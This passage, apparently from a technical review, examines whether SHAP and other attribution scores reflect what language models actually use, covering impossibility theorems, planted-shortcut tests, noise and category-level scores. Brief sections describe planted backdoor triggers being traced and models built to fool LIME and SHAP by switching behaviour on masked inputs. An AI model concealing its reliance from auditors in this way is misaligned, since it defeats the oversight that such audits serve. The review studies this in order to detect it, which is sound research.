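Ordinary training did not prevent the failure in these experiments, so the theorem is hard to dismiss as a curiosity. The image results are weaker evidence against SHAP, because the correct answers were for single pixels while the SHAP software masked whole blocks of pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test text, and deleting a word is a very different change from moving a number by a tenth of its range.

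### Rankings across retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, address a different kind of claim: that one input matters more than another for models of a certain type, whichever training run produced them. They prove that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model's scores put one input above another, so does the ranking.
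- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking orders every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in Bilodeau's sense.)

The proof relies on a condition called the Rashomon property, after the Rashomon effect. A class of models has this property if, for any two inputs in a correlated group, one model gives the first a higher score than the second and another model does the reverse.

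Suppose one bug-fixing model gives the comment a higher score than the method name, and another, trained on the same data, does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put either the comment or the name first. If it puts the comment first, a stable ranking must do so for both models. But the second model scores the name higher, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. That completes the proof, which Caraker and colleagues have checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

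The contradiction follows almost immediately once two models disagree, so it matters more how often they do. If two inputs are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles inside a trained model gives an equally accurate model with their scores reversed. Caraker and colleagues show that retraining reverses the order of such a pair half the time. They also surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. A comment and a method name are not interchangeable, even if they carry the same information, so training might lead to the same one ranking higher every time, and the only way to find out is to retrain the model.

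For one fixed model, a ranking can be both faithful and complete, and Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. Their result therefore doesn't affect a ranking of comment types for one trained bug fixer, but a claim about bug-fixing models in general needs several training runs that agree. The proof also works for measures other than SHAP, such as removal effects, because "faithful" means agreement with whatever importance measure the researcher has chosen.

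Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, a method that averages the absolute SHAP scores of independently trained models and reports ties between features whose order isn't consistent across the models. They recommend using at least 25 models to bring the rate of reversals below 1%. It is easy to train that many small models on tabular data, but training that many language models takes a lot of compute.

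### Odd scores in small examples

Earlier critics had found simple models for which exact Shapley values seem wrong. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers the function f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² at x = 1, with a standard normal baseline. The average output is 0, so the input gets a score of +2. The function is already at its peak, so increasing *x* would lower the output, but someone who wanted a higher output might take the positive score as a reason to increase *x*.

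Another example is a product of independent inputs that each average zero. The product's expected value is zero unless all the inputs are known, so they all get equal scores, whatever their sizes. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each scores 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to the smaller input doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the larger one raises it by only 1%.

Another example from Kumar and colleagues is closer to what happens in text. Suppose the output is 1 if the input contains two facts, A and B, and 0 otherwise, so each fact scores 1/2. If the input also contains C, an exact copy of B, and the model can use either copy, A's score rises to 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each. The total for the repeated fact falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the output still depends on it just as much. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formula for the conditional expectation, but deletion gives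 the same result here.

They also doubt that the scores match what people want from an explanation. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, but SHAP compares the output with an average that perhaps no real input would produce.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use logic to define which inputs matter. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values, when fixed, guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. All other inputs are irrelevant.

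Their example has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and the first works as a switch. If it is 1, the output copies the second input, and if it is 0, the output copies the third. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The first two values guarantee this, so the third input is irrelevant. SHAP nevertheless gives it a score of 1/8 when missing inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the switch is missing, the output might copy the third input, so learning that this input is 1 raises the expected output.

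A relevant input can also score exactly 0. This happens to the switch for the input (1, 1, 1), because its positive and negative contributions cancel out. Huang and Marques-Silva found functions of four inputs in which an irrelevant input gets a larger score than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen with any number of inputs.

The SHAP software adds errors of its own. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its rankings with those from exact Shapley values in 3,200 cases with yes-or-no inputs, and only 3.5% of the software's rankings put all the inputs in the right order.

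Later work in this line attributes these errors to the value function and keeps Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) sets out conditions that a value function must meet to avoid them, though the new scores are at least as hard to compute as the old ones. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) uses a value function modelled on those in classical game theory. In the simplest version of this idea, a set of inputs has value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. For (1, 0, 1), the first two inputs then score 1/2 each and the third scores 0.

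This correction is unlikely to help with language models, because few sets of tokens guarantee an output whatever the rest of the text is. If only the full input guarantees the output, every token is relevant and gets the same score.

### What the theorems leave open

In all these examples, SHAP correctly computes what it is defined to compute. The score of +2 at the peak correctly gives the output's distance above average, and 1/8 is the correct average contribution when the switch may be missing. The mistake is to treat an average over many contexts as a fact about a single input. But people compute SHAP scores mainly to learn how a model treats a particular input, so this is only a limited defence of SHAP.

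A stronger reply is that Bilodeau's theorem is about each rule's worst result over a huge class of models. A user who knows more about the model may be able to exclude the bad cases. If the model is linear, for example, SHAP recovers its behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training could produce models with enough structure for the scores to be useful, which is why they ran experiments.

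Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much a user must already know about a model for an explanation of it to be informative. They call an explanation informative if the models that match both the output and the explanation form a less complex set than those that match the output alone, where complexity is how well a set of models can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. They conclude that explanations of single predictions are meaningless unless the model is known to be simple in some way. That conclusion is too strong to apply to every trained model, because a particular training process may never produce the models that make an explanation uninformative. But the user still has to show that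 an explanation is informative, and a large language model is not simple in the way a shallow tree is.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, give a guarantee that does not require the model to be simple. They first show that an input can score zero on every example in the data even though the model's output depends on it. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data, and the model's behaviour on those combinations can hide the dependence. To prevent this, they shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the scores. If an input's average absolute score is then at most ε, some function that ignores this input matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε, where *d* is the number of inputs and the output lies between 0 and 1.

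This guarantee can be useful for a table with ten columns. For a text of 200 tokens, d² is 40,000, so the average score would have to be below 0.00000025 to guarantee an error below 0.01. The guarantee also applies only to the shuffled data, which for text means sequences where each word comes from a different document. A model's behaviour on such sequences is weak evidence of how it treats real prompts.

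The theorems therefore show that satisfying Shapley's axioms is not enough reason to trust a score. SHAP scores could still predict the effects of removing tokens well for a given language model and task, but we need experiments to show that they do.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that answer it. Suppose the question is whether the output ever rises by at least ε when one input increases by up to δ. The user tries random values in that range and looks for a rise. If the output can change by at most *L* per unit of input, any rise of height ε must be fairly wide, and each random try has a probability of about 2ε/(Lδ) of landing on it. After *n* tries,

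sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the specificity is 1, because a model that doesn't respond never produces a false alarm. The same limit on how fast the output can change does not rescue SHAP, since the impossibility proof also works with gentle bends.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, so five tries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of tries needed rises steeply when several inputs can change together, because each try then succeeds with probability 0.4 to the power of the number of inputs. Ten inputs need about 22,000 tries for a sensitivity of 90% (the paper rounds this to 20,000), and 20 inputs need about 210 million. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

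Nearly all of that computation goes into searching for any change that might matter. A researcher who already has a specific change in mind, such as deleting the comment from a buggy method, needs to run the model only twice.

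## What do experiments show about whether token scores match what models use?

To test an attribution method, researchers must already know what the model relies on. With ordinary text they don't, so they often plant something in the data that decides the output, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether it gets the highest score. Good methods usually find a single planted token. The scores are much less reliable when several parts of the input carry the same information, or when the model has already learned the answer in training.

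### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a test of this kind for models that classify text. They used short movie reviews (a data set called SST-2), long movie reviews, and Wikipedia comments that may be toxic. They copied some of the examples, inserted artificial tokens at random positions, and changed the label to follow one of three rules:

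- Single token: `#0` means label 0, and `#1` means label 1.
- Token in context: `#0` or `#1` decides the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both `#0` and `#1` are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

They trained one model on the data with these extra examples and another on the original data. On new texts that all contained the shortcut, the first model was right at least 99.7% of the time. The second was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. These results show that the first model used the planted tokens.

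They then ranked the tokens with several attribution methods. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, counting only the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others. The table shows the results on short movie reviews for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
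|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average of its numbers | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

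These reviews average 20 tokens, so a random ranking would have a precision of about 0.05 for the single-token rule and 0.10 for the other two. Every method in the table scores higher than that, most by a wide margin.

No method is best for both models. The length of the gradient vector works almost perfectly for BERT, with a precision of at least 0.87 on all three data sets, but for the LSTM it usually finds only one of the two tokens in a shortcut. On the Wikipedia comments, a user would have to read down to the 26th token in the ranking, on average, to find both parts of a token-in-context shortcut.

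Small choices within a method matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking its length cuts the precision of gradient scores for BERT from 0.99 to 0.41, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. On long movie reviews, Integrated Gradients finds the single token BERT relies on 99% of the time with a mask as the baseline, but 28% with padding.

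Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, but they found that LIME, the most similar method in the table, did well. SHAP should also find a token that decides the label on its own, because adding that token changes the output whatever other tokens are present.

But a planted token is close to the easiest case for any method, because nothing else in the text gives the same information. In the Java example, by contrast, the method's name might also contain the comment's information. Each result also comes from a single trained model, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

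### Planted text in newer models

Researchers now run similar tests on text generators. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses a model's attention to trace an output back to particular texts in the prompt. One test used agents with a backdoor, where a text planted by an attacker triggers unwanted behaviour. Across five ways of creating the trigger, the method found 94% to 100% of the planted texts. Removing the texts it selected cut the attack's success rate from 76–93% to 2–7%. This is strong evidence that the selected texts included those that caused the behaviour, although 40% to 44% of them were not planted.

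Models that reason in steps are harder to explain because a sentence in a maths question may affect the answer indirectly, through the first line of the solution. The usual procedure holds the earlier lines fixed when it scores the answer, so it misses this indirect influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, which traces the influence back through the solution. Suppose the answer gets 60% of its score from the first line, and the first line gets 50% of its score from a sentence in the question. CAGE gives that sentence a score of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, even if it has no direct effect on the answer.

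One experiment compared CAGE with the usual procedure on maths questions that had irrelevant sentences inserted, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A sentence from the original question counted as covered if its share of the total score was between half and one and a half times an equal share. When sentences were scored by removing one at a time, the usual procedure covered 19% to 26% of the original sentences, and CAGE covered 42% to 44%. With Integrated Gradients, the usual procedure covered 16% to 58%, and CAGE made little difference for most of the models.

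Coverage is a poor measure of whether a method can tell real sentences from irrelevant ones. If the irrelevant sentences don't outnumber the real ones, a method that gives every sentence the same score gets perfect coverage. Deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. It fell faster with CAGE in all 80 comparisons across three data sets. On the maths questions, the average improvement was 16%.

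### When the model already knows the answer

A model may not need a passage in its prompt if it learned the same facts in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested how this affects attribution in Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. They paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with six relevant passages, three from documents they would later train the model on and three from documents they held out. They scored the passages before and after this training.

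The comparison covered four methods. ContextCite removes random sets of passages and fits a linear formula, much like LIME. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, and TracLLM combines leave-one-out scores with a search for the most influential passages. TokenShapley combines Shapley values with a search for similar internal states of the model.

The rankings changed a lot after training. Agreement between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 on a measure that gives the top places the most weight and equals 1 when the order is the same. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell overall, while those from TokenShapley barely changed.

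Trinh and colleagues call such low scores unfaithful because the passage still supports the answer after training. This seems too harsh for methods that measure the effect of removing text. If the model can answer without the passage, a low score correctly predicts that removing it will change little, but it doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant.

The scores also failed to show which passages the model had seen in training. Trinh and colleagues adapted each method to label passages as learned or new, and the best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be because all six passages were relevant to the same question. Once the model has learned the answer from three of them, it can answer without any of the six, so all six scores can fall.

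*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports a similar limit in tests on biographies. Removing the sentences each method selected had a limited effect, because the models could write plausible text from memory.

Trinh and colleagues also report some of the best results for attribution in current models. They removed different sets of context segments and measured how well the scores predicted the change in the probability of the model's original response. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if one is random. On two question-answering data sets and one of news summaries, the correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite, from 0.75 to 0.94 for AttriBoT, and from 0.11 to 0.56 for TokenShapley.

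ContextCite has an advantage in this test because it fits its scores to this kind of change. AttriBoT's result is more impressive because it estimates the effect of removing one segment at a time, yet still predicts what happens when several are missing. So treating the segments' effects as independent works quite well for these tasks.

Scores that predict the probability of a response may not show what the model needs to answer correctly. In the cybersecurity test with Qwen3 32B, before the extra training, keeping only TracLLM's top three passages preserved the full accuracy gain from all six. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, because the other passages could partly replace them.

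### SHAP on a model's internal features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP scores with the effects of interventions. They scored features inside a language model, not input tokens. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and short movie reviews from SST-2.

The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise. This autoencoder has 32,768 features for the seventh layer of GPT-2, and the experiment used their values at the last token of each review.

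They then took three steps:

1. They trained two classifiers to tell from the features whether a review was positive. One was a linear formula, with an accuracy of 76.1%. The other was a small neural network that used only 116 of the features, with an accuracy of 73.5%.
2. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input to score how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output. They averaged the scores over 2,000 reviews.
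3. They strengthened one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

For the neural network, the three methods largely agreed with each other about which features mattered. The rank correlation was 0.80 between the two gradient methods, 0.62 between SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient × input. (For the linear classifier the methods are mathematically identical, so their agreement means nothing.) The scores matched the effects of the interventions much less well:

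| Classifier | Scores | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | the classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network | gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 and the 0.41 for the direction of the linear weights were statistically significant. A rank correlation of 0.28 is weak, because the order of the SHAP scores accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the order of the effects. This result is also fragile, because no individual result was significant after correction when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features. The average correlations with size in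 those repeats were 0.26 and 0.19 for SHAP.

They rightly conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that the scores are correct. Methods that explain the same classifier with the same background data can easily share the same errors.

The experiment provides less evidence about SHAP itself, because the scores explained the classifiers while the interventions changed GPT-2. The classifiers may have relied on features other than those GPT-2 uses to choose its next word. For the linear classifier, SHAP computes the Shapley values exactly, so estimation error can't have caused the weak correlation.

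The near-zero correlations with direction also have a simpler explanation, at least for the linear classifier. There, a feature's average SHAP score is

average score = weight × (average activity in the reviews − average activity in the background)

Xie and Al-Moubayed drew the reviews and the background texts at random from the same data. The difference between the two averages and the sign of the score are therefore mostly sampling noise. The classifier's weights don't have this problem, which may be why they predicted the direction better.

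Scores for single reviews avoid this averaging. In a test on 100 reviews, counting only features active in the review, SHAP's single-review scores had correlations with the direction of the effect of 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. For the size of the effect, the averaged scores did better with the neural network (0.37 against 0.08), but the difference with the linear classifier was not significant. The better choice therefore depends on whether the user wants to know the size of an effect or its direction, though neither kind of score is accurate.

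Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test where the correct answer was known, using 100 pairs of sentences. In some pairs they deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment. In others they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction after 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions.

The experiment tested whether SHAP gave higher scores to features that the edit had changed than to those it had not. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

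They suggest that a deletion changes many features by small amounts, which makes each change hard to detect. The design may also have contributed, because they read the features at the last token, and the added clause always comes at the end, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. The two conditions therefore differ in the position of the edit as well as in whether sentiment was added or removed. Still, attribution plausibly has trouble with missing information. For example, a heatmap of an uncommented method has no score for the comment that would have revealed the bug.

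*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a better result for internal features in a model with a planted trigger that makes it answer in French. Gradient scores ranked three features linked to the trigger among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. But a high score did not guarantee that a feature controlled the trigger. In the model's late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps produce French words, even if changing it doesn't affect whether the trigger works.

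### Why the scores vary

**Choice of method.** Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they came across disagreeing explanations in their daily work. Bastings and colleagues show a movie review in which, for the same BERT model, one method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score, two others give it the lowest, and a fourth gives it a middling score.

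Methods can disagree and still both be correct if they measure different things, as in the "not bad" example, where leave-one-out and SHAP gave the word "bad" scores of opposite sign. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) finds a similar pattern in text generators. Some methods pick out a small set of tokens that is enough to produce the output, some pick out a broad set whose removal changes the output, and others spread their scores over most of the text.

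**Sampling noise.** SHAP software samples the partial inputs, so running it again on the same text and model can change the scores. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) ran KernelSHAP ten times on each text and compared the top-scoring quarter of the tokens between runs. They used about 2,450 partial inputs for a text of 200 tokens. Their results for BERT on long movie reviews imply that, for at least half of the reviews, a typical pair of runs shared no more than 55% of these tokens. Two random selections would share 25% on average.

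The runs agreed much more closely when Zafar and colleagues scored whole sentences directly instead of tokens, partly because a text has far fewer sentences than tokens to rank. Adding up the token scores in each sentence did not improve agreement in the same way. The top sentences chosen by this method often varied more between runs than the top tokens did.

More samples reduce the noise, up to a point. When Bastings and colleagues used LIME to find a single planted token in Wikipedia comments, its precision for BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 masked texts to 0.98 with 1,000, but changed little between 1,000 and 3,000.

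**Random seeds in training.** A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Zafar and colleagues trained BERT twice on the long movie reviews, with different starting values, and compared the SHAP scores. The highest-scoring quarter of the tokens was never exactly the same for both models, while the highest-scoring quarter of the sentences was the same in 53% of reviews. On Wikipedia articles, however, the token rankings agreed better than the sentence rankings.

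*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that 40% to 60% of the most important parts of the input differed between seeds. Caraker and colleagues ranked tokens by attention weight in slightly different versions of a small BERT model and found an average correlation of 0.64 between the rankings. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021), however, reports that different starting values had only a limited effect on BERT's scores. These findings are compatible, because two sets of scores can be closely correlated even when their top tokens differ.

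Two models trained with different seeds may rely on different tokens, so their scores can differ and both be right. Sampling noise is a different problem, because two runs of SHAP on one model estimate the same Shapley values. If those runs disagree, at least one is wrong.

The way a tokeniser splits text affects the scores even if the model treats the words the same way. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "spending", which a tokeniser may split into "sp" and "ending". Suppose a model's output rises by 0.6 if the text contains "spending", "costs" or both. If each word is one token, SHAP gives each 0.3. If "spending" is two tokens and the model needs both to recognise it, "costs" gets 0.4 and the two pieces get 0.1 each. The total for "spending" falls from 0.3 to 0.2, although the model relies on the word just as much.

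Removing part of a word or name can also create text that makes no sense, such as the name of a Florida city that doesn't exist. The Captum paper therefore recommends letting the user choose the units, such as words, phrases or whole sentences. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that very small tokens may make faithful scores harder to recover from a limited number of model runs, but doesn't measure the effect.

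**Randomness in generated text.** *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out that when a model samples its words, one different token can change the whole explanation. Sampling also adds noise to methods that compare complete answers. If an answer's similarity score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a leave-one-out score of 0.05 could easily be noise.

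Naudot and colleagues asked gpt-4.1-mini to suggest a diagnosis from lists of 4 to 10 symptoms. They compared several faster methods with Shapley values computed from a fresh answer for every combination of symptoms. Shapley values computed from stored answers matched these most consistently as the number of symptoms changed, while the match for leave-one-out varied much more. Averaging several answers for each combination reduces noise but multiplies the number of model runs.

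### Models built to fool SHAP

SHAP can also fail when someone builds a model to hide what it relies on. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with models that follow a discriminatory rule on realistic inputs but switch to a harmless one when an input looks like the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create. Both methods compute their scores mainly from these artificial inputs, so the explanation shows the harmless rule.

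The same trick could work on text. Suppose a model that screens job applications rejects every application containing a certain word, but accepts any text that contains a mask token. If rejection counts as 1 and acceptance as 0, masking any token in a rejected 200-token application changes the output from 1 to 0. SHAP therefore gives every token the same score, 1/200 or 0.005, including the word that caused the rejection.

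Leave-one-out with the same mask doesn't reveal the word either, because it gives every token a score of 1. Replacing the word with another ordinary word would reveal it, because the model would then accept a text without a mask. An auditor who suspects manipulation should therefore test the model on realistic texts.

A company can also hide a model's reliance on a feature by changing how it encodes the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that re-encoding a protected attribute, for example by dividing a continuous variable into ranges, can lower its SHAP importance while the model keeps using it. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes an attack that reduced the SHAP value of a protected attribute to effectively zero in a model that predicts diabetes. Both results are for tabular data, where the encoding is easier to change than in text.

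Gradient methods have a different weakness, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews. In many common networks, a tiny change to the input can completely change the gradient scores while barely changing the output. This happens because the network's output is made of straight pieces joined at corners, where the slope, and with it the score, changes abruptly.

### Which kinds of reliance the scores reveal

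Attribution works best when one token or passage determines the output and nothing else can replace it. Removal-based methods also predict quite well what happens when several parts of the context are missing, but they often miss information that the model has from another source, either its training or a different part of the input. Standard methods also miss influence that passes through earlier lines of a model's own output.

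A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. If SHAP gives the comment in the Java method a high score on every run, that is good reason to suspect that the model uses it, and deleting the comment can test this. A low score could mean that the model ignores the comment, but it could also mean that the method's name carries the same information or that the model has learned the usual fix.

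There is little direct evidence that SHAP's token scores match what models use. The planted-shortcut tests did not include SHAP, and Xie and Al-Moubayed applied it to the internal features of a small, old model. The best results on newer models come from methods that score whole passages. Those models have at most 32 billion parameters and are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. Researchers who use SHAP's token scores for a language model still have to check them against that model's behaviour.

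## Why can the sum of token scores misstate the effect of a category?

Even if every token's SHAP score is exact, the total for a category can misstate the category's effect. A comment can have a large total even when deleting it would change nothing, and it can rank above a method name whose removal would have a larger effect. This happens because SHAP divides the credit for joint effects among single tokens, while the researcher is asking about whole categories.

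The usual argument for summing token scores is that the category sums preserve the total, but this is a weak reason because there are endless ways to divide a total into parts that add up to it. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that if every token belongs to exactly one category, the category totals satisfy efficiency, meaning they add up to the same change in output as the token scores.

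### Three numbers for one category

Let N be all the tokens in the input, G one category of them, and v the value function. Three numbers could each serve as "the importance of G":

- The token-sum score is the sum of the SHAP scores of the tokens in G.
- The group Shapley value is G's average contribution when whole categories, not tokens, join the input in every possible order.
- The removal effect is v(N) − v(N without G), the drop in output when G alone is missing.

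The group Shapley value uses Shapley's formula unchanged, with categories as the players. With only two categories, the group value of G is the average of the change in the model's output when G is added to an empty text and the change when G is added to the other category. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (Kwon, Lee and Pouliot, 2024) shows that no other rule satisfies all four Shapley axioms at the level of categories. The token-sum score therefore violates at least one of these axioms whenever it differs from the group value.

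### Splitting the output into interaction terms

To see where the three numbers part ways, we can write the value function as a sum of terms, one for each set of tokens:

v(S) = Σ of a_T over every set T contained in S

The term a_T is the part of the output that appears only when all the tokens in T are present, after subtracting the terms for all smaller sets within T. Any value function can be written as a sum of these terms in exactly one way. For "not bad", which the model rated at +0.3, the terms are −0.1 for "not", −0.6 for "bad" and +1.0 for the pair.

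SHAP splits each term equally among its tokens. "Bad" gets its own −0.6 and half of the +1.0, which gives the −0.1 from the original calculation. Deleting "bad" from the full phrase removes its own term and the whole pair term, so the rating drops by −0.6 + 1.0 = 0.4.

The same bookkeeping works for categories. Say that T touches a category if it contains at least one of the category's tokens. Then

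token-sum score of G = Σ over T of ( |T ∩ G| ÷ |T| ) × a_T

group Shapley value of G = Σ over T touching G of a_T ÷ (number of categories T touches)

removal effect of G = Σ over T touching G of a_T

The token-sum score gives G a share of each term proportional to the number of the term's tokens in G. The group value splits the term equally among the categories involved, however many tokens each has. The removal effect counts the whole term, because a joint effect disappears when any of its tokens is removed. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) derives the equal split and the full count as parts of a general scheme that sorts explanation methods by how much of each interaction they include.

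A language model's output often depends on combinations of tokens. Fumagalli and colleagues examined a sentiment model on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowered the rating on its own, yet its SHAP score was positive because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

These interactions may not match the units that people have in mind. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, measured what share of the interaction strength involving a phrase came from terms that contain the whole phrase. For "mesmerizing performances" in a movie review, the share was 74% in BERT-large and 75% in LLaMA, so about a quarter came from terms with only one of the two words. For "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, the share was 43% in BERT-large. These examples are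 hand-picked, but they give reason to doubt that a model's interactions will stay inside categories that a researcher has drawn up for other reasons.

### Equal token scores, opposite removal effects

Suppose category H is a two-word comment, "notify devices", and category P is a single name, `adapter`. The output is worth 1 if the model writes the missing line of the Java method and 0 if it doesn't.

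In the first case, the model produces its output only when all three tokens are present. The only term is a_T = 1, for the full set. Two of its three tokens belong to H, so the token-sum scores are 2/3 for H and 1/3 for P. The term includes tokens from two categories, so each category has a group value of 1/2. Removing either category eliminates the whole output.

In the second case, any one of the three tokens is enough. The terms are +1 for each token, −1 for each pair and +1 for all three together. The pair terms are negative because a second token adds nothing once the first is there. The three tokens still play identical roles, so SHAP gives each of them 1/3, and the token-sum scores are still 2/3 and 1/3. The group values are also unchanged, at 1/2 each. But removing either category now changes nothing, because the other one is enough.

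| Case | Category | Token-sum score | Group Shapley value | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three tokens needed | H (two tokens) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| | P (one token) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Any one token enough | H (two tokens) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| | P (one token) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

A researcher who sees only the token sums would conclude in both cases that the comment matters twice as much as the name. But adding either category to the same text has the same effect, so the symmetry axiom, applied to categories, requires that they get equal scores. The token sums violate this requirement, while the group value meets it.

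The group value is also the same in both cases. No scores that satisfy efficiency could match the removal effects in either case, because the scores must add up to 1, while the removal effects add up to 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. So no method of dividing the credit can replace measuring the removal effect.

### A reversed ranking

In those two cases, the token sums differ even though the categories are equally important. Token sums can also rank the less important category higher. Suppose H is now a four-token comment and P is a one-token name. The name alone adds 0.2 to v, and all five tokens together add a further 0.6 that no smaller set does, so v is 0.8 for the full input.

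| Category | Token-sum score | Group Shapley value | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (four tokens) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| P (one token) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The comment, H, holds four of the five tokens in the large term, so its token-sum score is 4/5 × 0.6 = 0.48. The name, P, gets the remaining 0.12 plus its own 0.2, for a total of 0.32. The token sums therefore make the comment 1.5 times as important as the name. But the comment has no effect without the name, which has some effect on its own. Both the group values and the removal effects rank the name first.

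Averaging over many bugs would not correct this mistake if the same pattern kept recurring. Readers also can't detect it from the token scores, which are correct Shapley values (0.12 for each token of the comment and 0.32 for the name).

With two categories, the group values always rank them in the same order as the removal effects. Under either measure, terms that involve both categories add the same amount to each, so only the terms within a single category affect the order. With a third category, the two orders can differ. In the earlier example, the comment and the method name each raise the probability of the missing line from 0.2 to 0.8, and having both adds nothing more. Suppose that the 0.2 comes from the surrounding code and that removing this code lowers the probability by 0.2 in every case. The group values are then 0.3 for the comment, 0.3 for the name and 0.2 for the code, while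 the removal effects are 0, 0 and 0.2. The code has the lowest group value, but it is the only category whose removal lowers the probability.

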